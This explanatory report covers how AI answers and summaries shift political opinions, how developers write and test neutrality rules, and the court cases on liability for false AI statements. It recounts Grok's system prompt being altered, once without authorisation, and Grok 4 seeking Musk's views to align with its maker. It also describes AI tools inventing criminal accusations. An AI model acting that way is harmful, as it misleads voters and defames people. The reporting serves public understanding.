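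Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised the slant, and their views seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't. The views of people who said they knew more than average about AI shifted slightly less on some measures. Neither comparison is reliable, because the groups were small and the researchers could not assign people to them at random.

A short search summary can also change opinions, without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. The researchers measured the effect as

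d = (average with the summary − average without it) / standard deviation

A d of 0 means the summary made no difference. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 puts the average person who read a summary above about 60% of those who did not. The summaries that stressed benefits changed attitudes by 0.25, and those that stressed harms changed them by −0.27. Only the summaries that stressed harms significantly changed what people intended to do (−0.21) and which policies they supported (−0.23).

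The summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. If the same is true of local politics, our voter would be easier to sway on the bus tax than on abortion.

Slanted writing assistants can influence opinions too. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions affected the opinions these people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Fisher and colleagues describe the wider evidence on writing suggestions as mixed, because some studies have found no such influence.

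### What do ordinary answers do?

These experiments show what a slanted model could do, but a typical chatbot isn't instructed to argue for one side. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on default products. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. The summaries, all factually accurate, came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote one version with no political instructions and two with a deliberate slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

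| Summary | Average opinion (1 = very conservative, 5 = very liberal) | d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

GPT-4o's ordinary summaries thus had about half the effect of its deliberately liberal ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the ordinary summaries moved opinions by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the effect was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The study had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether Wikipedia moved opinions too. It also covered only two events, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but GPT-4o tended to frame similar events in a liberal way as well.

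Fisher and colleagues found another sign that ordinary answers can change opinions. On topics that liberals usually support, even their neutral model moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the shift may have come from learning about the topic rather than from a slant in the model.

An assistant's default suggestions can also change how people express themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics related to their culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. They also made the Indian participants' writing more Western in content and style, although nobody had set up the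 model to promote Western culture.

This influence differs from that of a reply in standard English because the text appears under the user's own name. If developers later train models on such text, the models will have fewer examples of how Indians write unaided. The experiment was small, though, and did not show whether people keep the Western style once they turn the suggestions off.

### Can AI answers correct false beliefs?

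Language models can also persuade people toward more accurate beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

This is among the best evidence that a conversation with a model can have a lasting effect, but the researchers had told the model to change people's minds. A chatbot without that instruction might be less persistent. In NPR's test, such chatbots usually corrected the foreign propaganda, but NPR did not measure whether readers believed the corrections.

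Corrections also depend on the model having the facts. A model can draw on decades of evidence about the moon landings, but on a topic with little reliable information, such as the bus tax, it may confirm a voter's mistake.

### Would the effects last outside an experiment?

The experiments by Fisher, Xu, Shu and their colleagues measured opinions soon after people had read the text or talked to the model. None followed participants for weeks, so the changes may have faded. The participants also had to engage with the material. In everyday searches, people can skip an AI Overview, and the typical one in Pew Research Center's data was only 67 words long.

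Real use could also have a larger effect, because people ask chatbots questions repeatedly. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, senior author of the history study, calls its effects modest but suggests that they could compound with frequent use. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some support, since people in its experiments who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Those experiments did not test political opinions, and people also hear about politics from friends, newspapers and the other side.

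One estimate for older media, cited by Fisher and colleagues, is that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. This is hard to compare with the results of the AI experiments, because it describes real votes, while the experiments measured answers to survey questions and imaginary budgets.

The effect of an AI answer also depends on what the person would otherwise have read. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) finds that AI summaries of news articles were often less slanted than the articles themselves. But the summaries sometimes added a slant that matched the outlet's reputation. For example, 9% of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received a right-leaning summary, and 1% received a left-leaning one. Readers may therefore get a more balanced account if they switch from a partisan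 newspaper to AI summaries, but a more liberal one if they switch from Wikipedia to GPT-4o.

The eight models in IssueBench mostly took the same stances, so even a small effect on public opinion could add up across millions of readers. Newspapers' effects partly cancel out because the papers lean in different directions.

Researchers could use the extension that Agarwal and Sen built to hide AI Overviews from a random group for several months, then ask everyone about subjects they had searched for. Any difference between the groups would show how ordinary AI answers change beliefs compared with ordinary search results.

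## What do developers do to balance or steer the answers?

A developer can change how its model answers political questions by retraining it or adding a few lines to its system prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published rules they use for this. Each company describes neutrality as a goal, but their rules differ on what a neutral answer contains and which sources deserve trust.

### What the rules ask for

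OpenAI sets out its main rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a formal framework for model behaviour. A model should take an objective point of view by default, and it should be able to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* gives taxation as an example. The model should set out the pros and cons without taking a stance, and should not steer users by leaving out an important view. A voter who asks about a bus tax should therefore get both sides of the argument.

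Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can change many of the models' default behaviors. Suppose a taxpayers' group builds an "election helper" and tells the model to stress the cost of a proposed tax. OpenAI forbids the group from presenting the helper as neutral while secretly pushing that agenda. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also bars models from quietly following instructions in a way that would mislead the user, but makes an exception for instructions marked as confidential. A voter who uses the helper therefore depends partly on OpenAI noticing what the group has done.

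Nobody can override the Spec's separate rule on fairness. In one example, the model should give a proof the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. In another, it should report average test scores by ethnic group when a user asks for them, because refusing would withhold facts.

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a document by Askell and Carlsmith that relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. On political subjects, they ask Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions. Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses can change these defaults. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write some of the training data,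 so its guidance can affect answers even when a system prompt doesn't mention politics.

xAI's prompts for Grok give more direct instructions about sources. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a prompt from May 2025 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of a later prompt, tells the model to search for sources that represent all parties to a controversy, and to assume that subjective views from the media and X users are biased. Grok could make politically incorrect claims if it had good empirical evidence for them.

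This scepticism runs against the preference for government bodies and newspapers that Schuster and colleagues found in most open models. It could help when a transit office reports on its own punctuality, but it could do harm when a county gives the polling hours. xAI can rewrite a prompt at any time, so Grok may no longer have these instructions.

### What happened when Grok's instructions changed

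In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company had reverted the change. The line excluded sources because of their conclusions, regardless of how reliable they were. Someone reading an answer about misinformation could not have seen that these sources had been excluded.

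Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X without authorisation. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Neowin reports that the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company introduced stricter checks and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Published prompts are useful only if they are complete. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July, xAI blamed prompt text that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the published prompt history.

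Another problem that month arose without any such instruction. The Decoder reports that, according to its logs, Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when people asked about abortion, immigration or the First Amendment, but not when they asked about the best type of mango. Its prompt did not mention Musk's opinions and included an instruction to find sources from all sides. Willison quotes an explanation from xAI, which said that the model was trying to align itself with the company. Grok apparently treated Musk's opinion as a good guide because his company had made it.

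xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such a line may stop the searches without removing the tendency behind them. A business that uses the model with its own system prompt might not have the line at all.

Nobody could have predicted the Musk searches from the published rules. People found them by reading the model's logs, which is a good reason to test models as well as publish rules for them.

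### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's bias evaluation of October 2025 used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as expressing personal political opinions or covering one side more fully. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias. That figure is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are biased.

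A month later, Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of prompts asking for help with opposite sides of the same issue. For the bus tax, one prompt might request an essay in favour and the other an essay against. A grading model compares the two answers. If the first is three careful paragraphs and the second is a short list with a warning, the answers are not even-handed.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* lists scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. KnowTechie reports 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

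Anthropic chose the topics, defined even-handedness and used its own model as the main grader. It also trains Claude towards the same ideal, so a high score for Claude partly shows that the training did what Anthropic intended. In the test's favour, a competitor's model scored highest, Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and anyone can download and run the test. The Decoder sees the project as an attempt to satisfy current political demands in the United States, and Fortune (2025) also connects it to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". That motive could have influenced which topics Anthropic chose, though it would not make the scores wrong.

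A more basic limit is that paired prompts measure how well a model helps each side when asked, not which way it leans when a user asks an open question. In the later round of readers' ratings that Hall describes, Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant, which fits its high score here. But those readers saw a left slant in Grok, while Anthropic found that Grok 4 performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readers may have seen a different version of Grok. A model could also write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one in its ordinary answers.

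OpenAI later tested whether its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that cover 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec and a note on what compliance would mean. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

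The test has fewer than three conversations per part of the Spec, so its overall score is a poor measure of political neutrality. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test does not weight the rules by importance or by how often they matter in real use. They also note that the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Tests like these are most useful for comparing a developer's models under fixed conditions, and they can't show whether the rules are good.

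### Three aims for a model when people disagree

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims that "balanced" can refer to. A model could present all reasonable views, adopt whatever view a user requests, or match the distribution of views in a population.

Suppose half the town supports the bus tax and 30% opposes it because of the cost. Another 15% would rather raise fares, and the remaining 5% opposes the tax because of a false rumour that the money will pay for a new office for the mayor.

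| Aim | What voters read |
|---|---|
| Present all reasonable views | Every answer gives the case for the tax, the objection about cost and the option of higher fares |
| Adopt a requested view | A voter who asks for the case against the tax gets only that case |
| Match the town | Of 100 answers, 50 support the tax, 30 object to the cost, 15 prefer higher fares and 5 repeat the rumour |

A model can't meet all three aims in the same answer. If every answer covers all reasonable views, the hundred answers don't vary the way the town's views do. Matching the town's mix of views would give five voters a falsehood and show most of the others only one side. Adopting a requested view gives voters what they asked for, but someone who already opposes the tax may never see an argument for it. The model must also decide which views are reasonable, and that decision would matter a great deal to supporters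 of higher fares.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules mostly combine the first two aims in the table, with several views by default and one view on request. Opinion studies such as OpinionQA measure the match with a population, so they can penalise a model for following its developer's rules. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 gets an OpinionQA score of

1 − |0.5 − p|

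where p is the share of the group that answers yes. The score is 0.9 if 60% of the group answers yes, but 0.55 if 95% does. The model is equally neutral in both cases.

### Does it help to tell a model whom to speak for?

Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. It is an easy way to get a model to adopt a requested view, and a researcher could use many personas to imitate a population. But earlier studies found that when models were told to answer as members of a group, their answers still matched the group's poorly, and newer work suggests that the method works much worse for some groups than for others.

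Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as people from 15 groups, each combining a gender with a race or ethnicity. Descriptions for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to be less varied and to use more words that set them apart from white or male personas. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups. Lutz and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models' responses were more uniform than people's.

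Models gave less stereotyped answers, and came closer to real survey answers, when the prompt used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or presented the person's details in an interview format. Larger models did not always do better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than an OLMo model a tenth of its size.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open models with people who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. One text was a Reddit comment, with some swearing, by someone who hoped men in politics would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. The table shows four women's ratings of the comment and a Llama model's probabilities, in per cent.

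| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama, told to be a woman | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, no persona | 0 | 7 | 40 | 52 | 1 |

Under the OpinionQA formula, the persona raised the model's match with the women only from 0.64 to 0.67. The model moved from one fairly narrow opinion to another, while the women disagreed with each other. Telling the model to be a man raised its match with four men from 0.76 to 0.91. Four raters are too few to judge either group, but the example shows how a persona can make a model present a divided group as nearly unanimous.

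Across the study, models without a persona best matched White and college-educated raters. For models with post-training, personas had little effect on average because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Personas moved the answers towards majority groups and away from minority groups, especially in ratings of offensiveness. Versions that were only pretrained did not show this asymmetry, so post-training may be a cause. Persona prompting can therefore make a model less representative of the groups that researchers most want it to represent.

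### Training models on many people's answers

Another approach is to train models on what different people think. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used World Values Survey answers from ten countries and 11 facts about each person, such as income, religion and occupation. During training, the model received a reward for choosing the answer that a person with those characteristics had given. On combinations of characteristics it had not seen, a small Qwen model chose correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training.

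The training let a small model match a large one, but the small model still got more than half of the answers wrong. The researchers also removed cases in which people with identical profiles gave different answers, about 9% of the samples. Roughly two-thirds of the samples had a unique profile, so there was no one to disagree with. Removing the conflicting answers makes the training data cleaner, but it teaches the model that each kind of person has one answer, even though two retired bus drivers with the same income and religion may well vote differently on the tax.

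Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, use several copies of a model and no demographic labels. Each copy, or agent, sees a few real people's answers as examples to imitate. The researchers choose the set of agents that makes this gap small:

gap = average distance between each person and the agent most like that person

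Suppose four residents rate the bus tax 1, 2, 9 and 10 out of 10. A single agent that rates it 5.5 is 4 points away from them on average. With two agents that rate it 1.5 and 9.5, each resident is 0.5 points from the closer one. Nguyen and colleagues report that their agents represented people better than simpler methods did, including on new tasks.

The gap is an average, so a small minority with unusual views has little effect on it, and the method may leave that minority without an agent. The method also needs people's real answers, which few small towns have collected. A chatbot that gives one reply would still need a way to choose which agent answers the voter or to combine the agents' answers.

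### Labels on sources

A company can label sources with ratings, as NewsGuard's browser extension does, instead of changing the answer. Before the midterm elections, chatbots cited partisan sites without identifying them as partisan, and labels could have warned readers.

Labels work only for sites that somebody has rated. A network as new as the one NPR investigated may not have a rating yet, and a site about one town's bus tax might never get one. Showing "not yet rated" would be more honest than leaving a blank space, but good local blogs would get the same label. Readers also have to notice the label, and few check citations. A warning in the answer's text would be harder to miss than one that appears only when the reader hovers over a link.

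Developers may have little commercial reason to add such warnings, since the colour markings in Li and Aral's experiment lowered people's trust in the answers.

### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space is misleading when one side is wrong about a fact. Suppose the bus tax is 20 cents per $1,000 of a home's value, and a campaign leaflet claims that the owner of a $190,000 home would pay $380 a year. The correct figure is $38. An answer that attributes one figure to supporters and the other to opponents looks fair, but it leaves the voter to do a calculation that the model could have done.

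The published rules partly address this. Askell and Carlsmith ask for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for several perspectives only where there is no consensus. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In Maginative's example of balance on climate change, the model should give both economic and environmental arguments about policy. The example does not require the model to treat human-caused warming as an open question.

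Tests of even-handedness can still reward false balance. If one prompt in a pair asks for an essay using the $38 figure and the other asks for one using the incorrect $380 figure, a good answer to the second would correct the figure. A grader that checks only for equal treatment might mark the model down for correcting only one user. Developers can avoid this by choosing disputes about values, but then the test won't measure how the model handles false political claims.

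Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a disputed matter as settled. Experts may agree on what a policy does but disagree on whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and a consensus in one country may not exist in another. A model that has learned to correct false claims might mistake an unpopular opinion for one, and this would be especially hard to notice if the answer cited an official source.

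A model can often avoid both mistakes by separating the parts of the question. It could tell the voter that the owner of a $190,000 home would pay $38 a year, show the calculation, and explain why some residents think the extra buses are worth that and others do not.

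## Are developers legally liable for false statements in the answers?

Courts have to decide whether an AI answer is the developer's own statement or a display of other people's content. Someone falsely accused in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if a search engine lists a page containing the same accusation, they usually have to pursue whoever wrote the page. An AI answer resembles both the newspaper article and the search listing, because it draws on other people's pages but puts the material in new sentences.

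The choice matters because many countries have an intermediary exemption, a legal rule that limits a service's liability for content others supply. The European Union's Digital Services Act has exemptions for services that only transmit data, services that keep temporary copies of it, and hosts, which store what their users supply. A host is not liable for unlawful material it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. A court can still order the host to remove the material, so the exemption mainly protects it from paying damages.

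### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled that an AI Overview was Google's own statement. The case, 26 O 869/26, concerned a publishing house with 12 imprints and one of its companies. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes". It associated the publishers with other firms and with subscription traps, and claimed that they often changed their names to be harder to trace. One source was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers, and none of the pages the overview linked to connected them with that company.

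The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers complained again through an online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it had only summarised other people's pages and that the links made this clear to users. The court, LG München I, disagreed. The overview answered the question in new wording, presented the material in a new order and included advice on what to do. Only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms. Most importantly, the text contained claims that did not appear on any linked page. The court therefore refused to apply the exemption for hosts. On 28 May it ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

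The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless, because German law requires anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights to stop it, even without being at fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The order is interim, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

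### Why earlier search rulings did not protect Google

In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator has to act only after somebody reports a specific and obvious violation. The court reasoned that the operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and usually can't investigate their claims. A duty to check every page would also threaten a service that people need in order to use the internet. In its 2013 ruling on autocomplete, the court treated the suggestions as the search engine's own content, but still required the operator to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

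LG München I found that these reasons did not fit AI Overviews. Google can check an overview by comparing it with its source pages, without contacting anyone. People can also manage without overviews, because ordinary search results already help them navigate the internet. Unlike an autocomplete suggestion, which only adds to a question, an overview answers it.

The court also reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have nobody to hold responsible for a false statement that took some research to disprove. They could not sue the law firm, because its warning made no claim about them.

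That argument is convincing when an AI search tool has invented a connection. The court's point about checking is also realistic, since Seo and colleagues had a small model compare claims with sources on a large scale. But this comparison finds only claims that the sources don't support, and can't establish whether the sources are right.

Some of the overview's claims, such as that nobody could reach the publishers by phone, may have come from customer reviews. The court held Google responsible for these too, because Google had reworded them and had not shown that they were probably true. By this reasoning, the developer of a tool that accurately summarises damaging reviews could be liable if the reviewers were wrong.

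### A different view in Berlin

Four days later, a regional court in Berlin took a different view of the same product. In case 52 O 62/26 eV, LG Berlin II (2026) heard a perfume distributor's complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask an AI questions. Both had listed cheaper imitations of the distributor's brands, with links to the sellers. The distributor made trademark and competition claims, so the court did not decide whether Google would be liable for a false accusation.

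| | LG München I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | Damage to a company's reputation | Trademark use and unfair competition |
| How users see the text, according to the court | A complete answer | A new format for search results |
| Who determines the content, according to the court | Google, through its AI and algorithms | The people who publish the web pages |
| Result | Google must stop most of the statements | The distributor lost |

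Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II found that Google did neither, because it had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The competition claim failed because a perfume distributor and a search engine do not compete, and Google received no payment for the links in the AI texts. The ruling doesn't address cases where Google ignores a complaint, because the distributor had stressed that its case was not about that.

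The law firm SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible. According to its *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the main difference is that the Munich text went beyond its sources while the Berlin text largely stayed within them. This explains the results better than it explains the courts' reasoning. The Berlin court thought users would recognise the text as a summary of search results even if it did not expressly refer to its sources. The Munich court held Google responsible even for claims that may have been in the sources. The courts would therefore probably disagree about liability for an accurate summary of a defamatory page.

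Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another law firm, argues for the Berlin approach. It argues that AI summaries depend on users' prompts and outside sources, and that treating every summary as the provider's own statement could lead companies to remove too much. It also cites an EU code of practice that calls for transparency and risk management from AI providers without attributing every output to them. But that code is not binding, and transparency rules do not settle who is liable for a false statement.

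The Berlin court relied on a doubtful finding that Google has no influence on which sources its AI texts use. Google designed the system that picks the pages for each answer, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited mostly different pages from Google's ordinary results. The finding may still have been reasonable in this case, because the distributor gave no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers.

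### Other German cases

German courts had considered AI answers before. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop Grok from spreading a false claim that Campact, a campaign group, received public money. Grok had posted the claim on X from its own account, which made it harder for xAI to present it as someone else's content.

The same month, a Frankfurt court refused an injunction against Google. PPC Land reports that plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement, but the court found that the text was not false when read as a whole. The judges still thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that businesses could therefore sue under competition law, because people who find an answer in Google's summary may not visit a business's website. A firm might have a claim even if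 the false statement is about a treatment it offers and not the firm itself.

A court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in September 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. When someone searched for the doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work, AI Mode reported a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that actually involved another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google refused to act, and it did not act on a lawyer's letter either. The court issued an order less than four weeks after the doctor first learned of the text. It remarked that Google could have found the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

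That remark places a lot of trust in the AI, which may agree with a complaint because the user seems confident. A person with something to hide could therefore use the same method to remove a true statement. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is a better test.

### Defamation in the United States

American defamation law puts more of the burden on the plaintiff. The plaintiff has to show that a false and damaging statement reached someone else, which lawyers call publication, and that the defendant was at fault. A private plaintiff usually has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, which requires no ill will, only that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

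Fault is hard to establish when nobody at the company read the answer before the user did. A court can't rely on what the model "knew", so it looks at the people responsible for the system. They may know that the model sometimes invents facts but not that it did so in this answer.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025 partly for this reason. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realised this was false and never published it. Walters argued that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent facts. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. It also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the answer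 as fact.

In a second case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements from its AI tools between August and October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented conviction connected with a shooting. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused on 24 July.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Delaware's standard is lower than the federal one, which requires a claim to be plausible, not just possible. The decision is therefore little evidence of whether Starbuck will win. Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory.

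Some of Starbuck's allegations look weak as evidence. To show publication, he relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on what it said about itself. Adams allowed the allegation because it was possible that the AI tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. But a chatbot can produce a precise figure without access to usage records, so Starbuck will need Google's data or testimony from people who read the false statements. He also described two people who had approached him about false statements they had received from Google's AI. Their testimony would be better evidence, if he can identify them.

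Starbuck's evidence of actual malice may be stronger. He complained publicly about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google's legal department received two letters of complaint from him before the first of the 22 statements. If these letters identified the false claims and reached the people responsible, Google's failure to act could be evidence of actual malice. But nobody had attached the letters to the court papers, so the judge could not tell what was in them. At trial, Starbuck would have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

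In the third case, *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company sued in 2025 because an AI Overview had stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says that there was no such lawsuit and that customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement. If the court treats Wolf River as a private company, Wolf River will need to prove only negligence. Evidence of cancelled contracts would also help it show that people read the statement and acted on it, which Walters could not do.

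### Does Section 230 cover AI answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Ordinarily, someone who repeats a false accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it. Section 230 removes that risk for online services, and courts have generally applied it even after the service learned that the content was false, which makes it broader than the EU's exemption for hosts.

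The law also defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If Google is partly responsible for the wording of an AI Overview, it is a content provider, and Section 230 does not protect it from liability for that text.

Critics of protection argue that this settles the matter, because the developer's model composes the sentences. If no other page accused Wolf River of anything, Google cannot attribute the accusation to an outside author. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the court did not decide the question.

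Supporters of Section 230 protection for AI answers cite earlier rulings on automated text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result placed a man's name next to words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because its software had only selected and shortened somebody else's text. Supporters see an AI summary as a more elaborate version of the same process. Courts have also asked whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, and a faithful summary of a false page does not add to the falsehood.

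A developer's legal risk depends partly on how well a chatbot's answers follow their sources, which AI search tools often misrepresent. Suppose a blog falsely reports that a bus driver running for mayor has a fraud conviction. If the chatbot quotes the blog and links to it, the developer has a good argument for protection from liability. If it paraphrases the blog accurately, the argument is weaker because the chatbot generated the wording. If it instead draws on a report about a different driver's conviction and attributes that conviction to the candidate, the developer has hardly any argument, since nobody else made that accusation.

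The Delaware ruling does not settle the dispute. Google argued only about publication, actual malice and damages, so Adams had no reason to rule on Section 230.

### Disclaimers, notice and correction

Developers often warn users that answers may contain mistakes. In *Walters*, the warnings helped OpenAI show that a reasonable reader would have doubted the answer and that the company had not acted with actual malice. Google made a similar argument in the Starbuck case, but Adams postponed ruling on it because there was no evidence yet of what the warnings said or which users had seen them.

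LG München I was less willing to accept that users should check for themselves. It compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court found nothing in the overview itself to suggest it was unreliable, and noted that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link. In Pew Research Center's browsing data, people rarely clicked the links in AI Overviews, which supports the court's view of readers.

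The two courts applied different laws, and the cases involved different kinds of readers. A journalist who has a copy of the real lawsuit can easily spot an invented accusation, while someone looking up a publisher may have nothing to compare the answer with. A general warning also appears with both true and false answers, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. The warning should count for less when the answer is specific and damaging and cites what look like good sources.

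In Germany, a complaint to the company can trigger a duty to check. The Munich court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. In the United States, a complaint can help to prove that the company knew a statement was false. But a model can write a different falsehood each time, so Google does not learn from a letter about one invented crime that its AI will invent another. A long series of complaints about the same person could still make it reckless for Google to do nothing.

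Notice also only helps people who find out what the AI wrote about them. The doctor in Aachen heard about the text from a colleague. Our voter might read that the bus driver has a conviction and choose another candidate without the driver ever learning of it.

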